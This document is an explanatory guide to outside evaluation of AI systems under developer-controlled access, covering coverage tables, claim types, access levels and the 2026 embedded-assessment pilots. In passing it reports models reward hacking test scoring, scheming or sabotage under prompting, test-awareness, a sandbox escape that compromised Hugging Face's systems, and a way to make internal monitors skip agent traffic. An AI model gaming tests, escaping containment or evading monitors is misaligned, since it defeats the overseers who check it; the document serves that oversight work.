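# Evaluating an AI system on a partial deployment when its developer controls access

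## What a partial evaluation is and who decides what it covers

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them. The developer is the company that builds the system and decides who may test it. The evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the system or reviews the developer's own evidence. Developers also test their own systems extensively, but they have products to sell, which is a large part of why outside evaluation exists.

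The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, lists the main kinds of test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing. Automated tests give a model large sets of questions or tasks, and software marks the answers. Agent tests give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, experts in a field interact with the model and try to get it to produce something dangerous. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. The institute thought the science was too new for these tests to certify a system as safe, and described an evaluation's result as a snapshot.

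The developer often commissions the evaluation. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

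Government institutes and some nonprofits can fund their own work, but they still need the developer's consent to see anything the public cannot. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, similarly says that outsiders can run some evaluations without the developer's help but need access for others. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but outsiders need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model or a copy of the current one without its safeguards. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give this access voluntarily and that, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

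### Why nobody can test everything

A single general-purpose model may answer homework questions in a phone app, edit code with access to a firm's files, handle complaints in Portuguese for a retailer that rents the model, and help the developer's own staff with research. Together, these settings make up the model's deployment surface, which covers all its products, users, tools, languages, internal uses and successive versions. The surface also changes over time. The AI Security Institute counts a new web-search tool, or a new option for customers to train the model further, among the changes that call for new testing after release.

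The capability surface is wider still, because it includes every kind of task the system might be able to perform, whether or not anyone has tried it. Nobody has a complete list of these tasks, and results on one kind can mislead evaluators about another. In the institute's tests, models' performance varied greatly across areas of cybersecurity, so a model that did badly at one kind of hacking task might still give real help with another. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods help little, because fixed sets of benchmark questions often fail to measure what people think they measure and case-by-case testing rarely scales.

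Evaluators also test only a small sample of what happens in the settings they reach. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the developer's tests of a 2025 model, gives the example of a model that inserts a security hole into roughly one in a million pieces of code. Ten thousand test prompts would have about a one per cent chance of catching it, while a hundred million real requests would produce around a hundred holes. Anthropic was worried about a model doing this on purpose, and found that none of the models it tested could time such a rare action in a simulated deployment of more than 1,000 calls. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures that nobody intended.

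Coverage is the share of a system's deployment or capabilities that an evaluation examined. Readers learn very little from a coverage figure unless they know what it is a share of. While Anthropic's staff were trying out versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming, the company ran an automated monitor over about 10% of the model's actions. That figure is a share of internal use only, and the monitoring covered none of what customers would later do with the model.

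An evaluation is partial when people want to draw a conclusion about more of the system than the evaluator examined. Nearly all evaluations are partial by that standard, but they differ in how much of the system went unexamined and in who decided what to leave out.

### How far into the system an evaluator can see

Two evaluators may give a model the same tasks and get different scores because they put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a hacking puzzle on a single attempt may solve it once the evaluator supplies software tools and allows more attempts. The AI Security Institute also rewords prompts, adjusts settings, trains the model further on similar tasks and breaks through its safeguards. Even so, it wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be close to the most a well-motivated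 user might achieve. A low score therefore reflects both the model's ability and the evaluator's effort, which are hard to separate. Elicitation can also make a score too high if the evaluator tunes the method on the same tasks used for scoring, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

The version the evaluator receives also matters. Developers often hand over a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training, before the final model exists. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4. An evaluator needs more than one checkpoint to see how a behaviour develops. Anthropic's researchers compared an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one and found that, when the model read artificial test scenarios, internal signals associated with fake or fictional material were stronger in the final version.

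How much of each version the evaluator can inspect is a separate matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three depths:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs. An evaluator asks for help with a dangerous experiment and records that the model refused. Sometimes the model's written reasoning is visible too.
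- **Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The evaluator can now see whether the refusal was a near thing. Charnock and colleagues also put further training on the evaluator's own data at this depth.
- **White-box access** lets the evaluator see and alter the model's internals. The evaluator can suppress an internal signal and observe whether the refusal disappears.

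Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment of this last kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, and in some scenarios the model then behaved worse, most often by complying with harmful requests. It still did no worse than two earlier Claude models. Input-and-output testing alone could not have isolated the effect. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model that can tell a test from real use may look harmless during the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted such access as of January 2026 on a model whose developer keeps its internals private.

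An evaluator's access can differ between models even within one study. When the UK institute tested four models for willingness to sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Outside testing from 2023 to 2025

The early tests were informal. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), first posted in March 2023 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, describes ARC's work on GPT-4 and Claude. In preliminary experiments, ARC found early versions of GPT-4, which had no extra training for the task, ineffective at copying themselves and keeping themselves running. Google later gave several outside groups some weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off its safety filters. That autumn the US and UK governments' institutes jointly tested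 an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. By 2025 tests before release were common at the largest developers, but testers often had very little time. The UK institute received a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Charnock and colleagues calculated that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that both had sent in their findings "on fairly short notice". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Access widened in 2026, when METR staff began to receive the employee-like access announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers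 worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot scheme as much more restrictive than the access its chief executive had promised.

### Why parts of a system go untested

Time and money account for many of the gaps. The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting the results. Tests with manual elicitation take one to two weeks, and full red teaming or studies with human participants can take several weeks. An evaluator with less than a week can run little beyond the automated tests. Some of the best tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Other testers complained that they shared a single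 connection to the model, with a cap on use. Developers must also assign staff to set up access and keep the model running for evaluators.

Other gaps come from legitimate secrecy. A developer cannot simply show outsiders its customers' private conversations, and details of how its safety filters fail would help attackers. Trade secrets can also leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can infer a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic likewise says that details of its computing resources and training are too commercially sensitive to publish. These are real reasons, but they mostly affect how to give access rather than whether to. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce most of the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, bringing evaluators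 on site, or issuing accounts that expire. Evaluators have secrets to protect too, and the UK institute asks for guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

The developer also has an interest in the result, because a bad finding can delay a release, frighten customers or strengthen the case for regulation. That interest can favor a high score on one test and a low score on another. A company that sells a model on its programming skill wants it to look strong at programming and weak at hacking, though the two abilities overlap heavily.

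A gap that comes from the developer's interest calls for a different inference. Suppose a developer has many products built on one model and an evaluator can test only some of them. If a lottery picks the products, the tested ones will on average resemble the others, and the evaluator can carry the result over with an allowance for chance. If the developer picks them after seeing its own internal results, that reasoning fails. The fact that a product is missing has become evidence about the product. In the language of probability:

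odds that a withheld product is unsafe = odds before × (chance of withholding an unsafe product ÷ chance of withholding a safe one)

If a developer is equally likely to withhold safe and unsafe products, the fact that it withheld a product doesn't change the odds that the product is unsafe. If it is three times as likely to withhold an unsafe product, the odds triple. Evaluators seldom know this ratio, so they can't routinely correct for it, and testing more of the permitted products doesn't help. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, which occurs when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones. Economists who study disclosure have asked how much a party's silence should count against it.

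Gaps due to time and money are not random either. Evaluators first drop the tests that need the most of both, and Canal's example suggests that those tests may be the ones that would expose the most dangerous abilities. But the evaluator chose what to drop and can publish the rule it followed. When the developer chooses the gap, the evaluator usually has only the developer's explanation.

In practice, a single gap can have all of these causes. A security objection may be both sincere and convenient. The developer sets the release date, even though it looks like an ordinary time limit. Chan told Axios that short windows, restricted connections and costly benchmarks all seem to him "downstream" of the evaluators' dependence on the companies' goodwill. That is plausible for the windows and connections, which the developer controls directly, but it may be too sweeping for the benchmarks, since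 some would be expensive under any arrangement.

Outside evaluators can rarely prove a developer's motives, and they don't need to. They can often find out more easily whether the developer chose which part of the deployment to withhold, and whether it had already seen results for that part. If both are true, the evaluators have no good reason to assume that the withheld part resembles the part they can see, even if the developer chose honestly.

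## State the claim and list what was not tested

A gap in coverage matters only if what was left untested could change the answer to the evaluator's question, so the evaluator has to define the question first. "Is it safe?" is too vague. More careful phrases can mislead too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Most readers would take the phrase to mean much more.

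### From a question to a target quantity

A target quantity, which statisticians call an estimand, is the exact number or statement about the whole system that the evaluator is trying to establish. To turn a vague question into a target quantity, the evaluator has to specify the system, version, users, outcome and period.

In an invented example, a developer sells an AI assistant. Half of the assistant's tasks come through a consumer chat app, and 20% come through an API, a programming interface that lets other firms build the assistant into their own software. Another 20% come through business agents, which carry out long jobs inside customers' computer systems, and the last 10% come from the developer's own staff. The developer gives an outside evaluator access to the chat app and the API, but not to the rest.

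For this assistant, "is it safe?" could become "what share of all the tasks that anyone gives version 3 in June ends in a serious error?" Each part of that question needs a precise definition.

A score applies to the whole system tested, which a version number doesn't fully identify. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and its harness, which is the software that manages the model's tools, memory and retries. GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the relevant parts stayed in the model's context.

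The evaluator needs a written rule for what counts as a "serious error" before testing starts. Here it means an answer or action that would probably cause injury, a large financial loss or a leak of private data if nobody caught it. The evaluator must also say what the errors are a share of. If an attack on the assistant's safeguards works in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success for much the same reason.

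The period matters even if the developer does not change the model. The AI Security Institute lists outside research as one reason to test again, because new methods may let users get more out of an old model.

With those choices made, the target quantity is a weighted sum:

overall error rate = 0.5 × chat rate + 0.2 × API rate + 0.2 × agent rate + 0.1 × internal rate

The evaluator finds serious errors in 10 of 1,000 chat tests, or 1%, and in 18 of 400 API tests, or 4.5%. If the tests resemble ordinary use, chat contributes 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate and the API contributes 0.9. The error rates for agent and internal use are unknown.

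Pooling the results gives 28 errors in 1,400 tests, or 2%. This is the right average for chat and API tasks together, because the evaluator tested them in the same five-to-two ratio as real use, but it leaves out the other 30% of the assistant's tasks. A developer could truthfully publish "a 2% error rate in independent testing", and most readers would think the figure described the whole assistant.

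### What each kind of claim needs

An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something or has done it. One observation proves it, even if the evaluator saw little of the system. The evaluator needs a way to run the model and permission to keep a record of what it did. For dangerous abilities, a copy without safeguards also helps, since a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could have done.

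The observation has to be genuine. A model may have seen the answer in its training data, or it may exploit a loophole in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI gives the example of METR's tests of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

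An absence claim is a claim that a system cannot do something or never does it. Partial testing can refute such a claim with one counterexample, but it can't prove one. An evaluator who writes "cannot" assumes that more effort would have made no difference. OpenAI reports that in the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tried. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound.

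A claim that an AI system never does something also covers settings that were not tested. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code, with opportunities to scheme. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In a real internal setting, the models did not scheme unprompted. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompts encouraged them to act as agents with goals or gave them a hidden goal. The result holds for particular settings and prompts, so "Gemini doesn't scheme" and "Gemini schemes" would both be poor summaries.

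It is easier to show that an assistant never did something when the claim covers a finished period. If logs cover everything the assistant did in June, and reviewers can reliably recognise the act in question, they can prove that it never happened in June. Outside evaluators seldom have both complete logs and a reliable way to recognise the act. Without both, they can still report that they saw no instance, along with the number of tests, the amount of effort and the settings.

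Rate claims require broad access more than deep access. Black-box access is enough for counting serious errors, but the evaluator also needs tasks that resemble real use in every part of the deployment, and figures for each part's share, which usually only the developer has. A comparison between two systems is a pair of rates, and OpenAI recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. Gaps in coverage weaken comparisons a little less than they weaken single rates. An evaluator who tests versions 2 and 3 of the chat app in the same way can say which makes fewer errors in chat, even without testing the business agents. That result doesn't establish that version 3 is safer overall, since it may have improved in chat and got worse elsewhere.

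Other claims concern the developer's practices, such as the claim that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. Questioning the model cannot settle whether this is true. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access to infrastructure such as the monitoring systems, to staff through interviews and meetings, and to documents such as agent logs and incident reports. An evaluator could then check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and how staff respond to the flags.

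One observation can still be enough to show that a practice has failed. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If the employee had found none, Anthropic would have learned little about the systems the employee did not attack.

### The coverage table

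Once the claim is fixed, the evaluator can go through the deployment surface part by part. For the invented assistant the table looks like this:

| Part of the deployment | Share of tasks | Access granted | Tests run | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 50% | Test accounts, usual safeguards on | 1,000 tasks, 10 serious errors | None |
| API | 20% | Test accounts, usual safeguards on | 400 tasks, 18 serious errors | None |
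| Business agents | 20% | None | None | Developer's choice. It cites customer contracts. It has its own test results and has not shared them. |
| Developer's internal use | 10% | None | None | Developer's choice. It cites unreleased research. The evaluator does not know whether it has test results. |

The most useful rows are the ones with no tests. These rows are hard to leave out when the shares must add up to 100%. If the developer won't give a full breakdown, the evaluator can add a row for "other or unknown".

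The share column counts tasks, so a one-line chat question and a six-hour agent job count equally. Business agents might make up most of the deployment if shares were measured by computing time. The evaluator should also say that the figures come from the developer and whether anyone checked them.

"Confidentiality" alone is not enough in the last column, which should also record who decided to leave that part untested and whether the developer had already seen results for it.

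A single row can cover customers whose setups differ. Some API customers may train the model further on their own data or give it tools that others don't have, so one group could have a much higher rate than the 4.5% average. The evaluator should split the row where tools, permissions or safeguards differ. Each row also needs a note of the kinds of task nobody tried, because the table covers only the deployment surface. For example, a thousand chat tests with no medical questions can't support a claim about medical advice.

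### Ranking the gaps

Share of use is the obvious way to rank gaps, and for some claims it gives the wrong order.

An untested part of the deployment matters to the overall error rate in proportion to its share of tasks multiplied by how far its error rate could plausibly differ from the evaluator's best guess. Each extra percentage point of errors adds 0.2 points to the overall rate for business agents and 0.1 for internal use, so the agents come first unless the evaluator is more than twice as unsure about internal use. The API result shows that this assistant's error rate can differ more than fourfold between parts of the deployment, which is a reason to take the agents seriously. Worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the missing results, show how far the untested parts together could change the overall rate.

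Now suppose the claim is that the assistant never tries to switch off the systems that monitor it. One attempt would refute this, so the opportunity to make an attempt matters far more than share of use. Internal use becomes the most important part to test, even though it is the smallest. The reason, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise inside the company, often long before release. A misaligned model there might set itself running without permission or tamper with its successor. It would have much less opportunity to do either in a consumer chat app.

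Once the evaluator has shown that the system can do something, no untested condition affects that claim. If the evaluator has looked for an ability and not found it, the untested conditions to cover first are those with the most capable tools and the largest budgets.

All of this involves guesswork about parts of the deployment the evaluator hasn't seen. It helps to write the ranking down before the results come in, because a reassuring result makes it easy to decide that the untested parts were never very important.

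### Apollo Research's four claims

In the autumn of 2026, Apollo Research designed an evaluation around explicit claims. An earlier paper, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), had sketched how a developer could build a safety case, a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) assigns part of this work to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer and try to verify or falsify its safety claims.

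Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplies the claims. Because people have used "scheming" for many different things, Apollo narrows it to one question: do models ever try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or later models, aligned and under control? It calls this subversion. To go on developing frontier AI safely, in Apollo's view, a developer must be able to say with confidence that:

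1. training gave the model no incentive for subversion;
2. strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it;
3. the model never attempted it during internal deployment;
4. the developer would detect subversive reasoning.

An evaluator with only the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale, cannot determine whether the claims about training and internal deployment are true, because the model contains no reliable record of what happened during either.

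Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what would count as evidence about training. Tests on checkpoints from the middle of training may catch a propensity before later training hides it, but they only show how the model behaves on the evaluator's tasks. To find out whether the developer was in effect rewarding the model for scheming, someone has to inspect the training data, the training environments and the records of what the model did in them.

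The data can also mislead an evaluator who doesn't know how staff responded to problems. Staff might notice alarming reasoning, train the model on examples that look better, and do the same each time the problem returns. Each step may be sensible, but Apollo Research thinks that after enough rounds this becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide such thoughts. Apollo therefore also wants a log of what staff saw and what they changed.

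Checking the claim about internal deployment requires records of that use, including use of earlier versions that the developer never released. Because the claim covers a finished period, complete records could in principle prove it, but only if reviewers would recognise an attempt at subversion. This claim therefore depends on the one about detection, because a log that shows no attempts is weak evidence if the monitor misses subversion. A final checkpoint helps with detection up to a point, because the evaluator can see whether that version's reasoning is readable. The evaluator still has to examine the monitors and how staff respond to them.

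The remaining claim, about propensity, suits final-checkpoint tests best. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it chose its moments well and investigators understood its reasoning too poorly to predict its behavior in other circumstances. Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training but is "very uncertain" about this, and it concedes that scheming could escape detection at every stage. It also plans to assess training runs itself, so it has a stake in the argument. Its case that evaluators need training records to settle claims about training doesn't depend on whether scheming is easier to detect during training.

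The wording of the propensity claim changed slightly when OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess all four claims from inside the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's version, in which strong evaluations and red teaming "do not elicit subversion". This is a claim about test results, so evaluators can settle it by running the tests. Apollo's version also infers something about the model's propensities, and that inference is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the untested settings.

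## Negotiate access and record what was refused

Rows with no tests in a coverage table usually result from a negotiation. An evaluator who has settled on the claim and ranked the gaps knows what to ask the developer for. The two sides then negotiate access to the model, information about it, time, conversations with staff, the right to publish, and escalation, meaning whom the evaluator can turn to when the developer refuses a request.

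### What to ask for

An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and a way to switch on and off the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. It also needs usage limits high enough for the planned tests. For the invented assistant, the evaluation estimates the rate of serious errors in ordinary use, so plain test accounts for the business agents would be more useful than any of these.

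Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 paper on access sorts the information useful to evaluators into four kinds: training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the developer's internal test results, and its safety measures. Evaluators who can read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can better tell whether the model lacks an ability or is following an instruction not to use it. Developers can share internal results as full transcripts or as only a yes or no. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a statement is easy for a developer to give and outsiders can't check it, but it puts the company on record.

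Evaluators can't list everything they need in advance. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, its tester found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the environment it runs in, made the company's system mislabel the traffic of internal AI agents, so the monitors skipped that traffic. According to the later paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The agreement therefore needs a procedure for requesting more access after work begins.

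Other kinds of access are less useful when evaluators have little time. The January paper estimates that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and documents are of little use to them if they have no time to read them. But during a long test, the developer may change the model so much that the results describe a version it never releases. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They spent six, and even then they could not query the model involved.

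Staff often know things that nobody wrote down, and evaluators can compare what they hear in interviews with the official account. But employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

The evaluator should secure the right to publish its requests and the developer's answers before asking for anything else. Without that right, readers can't tell whether the evaluator never asked about the business agents or asked but didn't get the information.

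### Three levels of access and the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level and matching EU standard | Access to the model | Information | Time | Errors that remain likely |
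|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; checkpoints; a helpful-only version; classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data; system prompt and tools; the developer's statements about its own tests; details of safety measures | At least 20 business days | Missed dangers, because the tests sample few of the possible inputs and depend on the evaluator's skill at prompting |
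| 2: state of the art | Adds further training on the evaluator's data, word probabilities and classifier responses | Adds the settings used to run the model and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Missed behaviour that is visible only in the model's internals, such as some deliberate underperformance |
| 3: more innovative | Adds full access to internals and training towards goals the evaluator sets | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and the thresholds of safety filters | More than 20 business days | Fewest errors about the model itself, though it may still change before release |

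Level 1 is especially weak against backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour, because an evaluator is unlikely to type the trigger by chance. Limited access can also lead to false alarms, since an evaluator who sees one alarming result and has no time to repeat the test may overstate the danger.

Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring signatories to offer at least level 1 access, plus training data, test sets and past results where the risk and the method call for them. They concede that the code is open to interpretation and that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. They based the levels on public information about current access, which may be incomplete. Still, the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted less than a week and would fall short of level 1 on time alone. Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading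 developers.

An evaluator shouldn't sum up its access with a single level, because a developer may grant a lot of one kind of access and little of another. More of one kind seldom makes up for a lack of another. Even with the whole training set, an evaluator who can see only outputs will struggle to find a backdoor. No level of access to the system will tell the evaluator much about whether staff read the alerts from their monitors. To find that out, the evaluator needs access inside the company.

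### The developers' case for limits

Developers worry about more than leaked trade secrets. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and thieves could steal an honest evaluator's credentials. Evaluators who work on site may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment, or hear complaints that employees haven't taken to their managers.

Legal exposure is another concern. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer that volunteers for scrutiny may take on legal risks that a less open competitor avoids. Assessments also take staff time, because someone must vet the visitors, set up their machines, supervise them and explain the company's systems.

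The same paper proposes remedies from banking, nuclear power and other industries. Evaluators can work on company laptops with logged activity and limits on what they take away, and can agree not to join a competitor for a set period. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who may be free to leave for a competitor at any time. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would save staff time. The paper argues that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because the purpose of an evaluation is to find problems.

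Some of these protections can weaken an evaluation. If a developer screens the evaluators' notes, it learns what they suspect. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. These clauses might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the worst findings would be the most likely to go unpublished.

### The September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment during internal testing and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident, which METR and Redwood Research investigated for six days, increased the pressure on developers to let outsiders see how they use their own models.

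In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei promised them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, a developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

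Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise, since a company could work with an outside auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but that the company can still require certain redactions.

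METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader scope than the categories in Amodei's pledge. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

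METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers might have interpreted it differently from METR if they had seen it.

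Gyges objected in September, before the team arrived, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The same is true of any voluntary arrangement. An evaluator can discourage revocation by negotiating a fixed term and the right to announce that its access ended early.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The announcement included protocols on scope, on-site security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication.

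Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on the four claims about subversion. For the first of two stages, OpenAI offered selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of staff interventions in training, and monitoring systems with the behaviour they had flagged. It also offered computing power and researchers who could explain the context. The words "selected" and "relevant" left room for dispute about who would choose the material.

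Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

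The rules on staff conversations are stricter. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

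If an engineer mentioned that staff had ignored a monitor's alerts for a week, Apollo would have to find the alerts in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumors. But an employee who isn't on the approved list can't raise a concern in any detail without the company finding out, and those may be the concerns an evaluator most needs to hear.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR may sample the run's checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and testing, and monitoring records. Within that run, it sets its own priorities and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The first phase excludes other training runs. The two organisations had also reached a preliminary agreement on a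 separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves each staff member and pays for computing, but doesn't pay Transluce.

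Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Because this applies to both good and bad results, the absence of results about an internal model isn't evidence of a problem. Readers also can't take reassurance about unreleased models from good results for released ones, since the unreleased models may be more capable and may already be used in the company's own research.

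The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations.

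Goodfire is embedding researchers who study models' internals, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They get unusually deep access to the model, but their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders can't rely on it as they would on an assessment written for them.

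### Whether the pilots keep the promise

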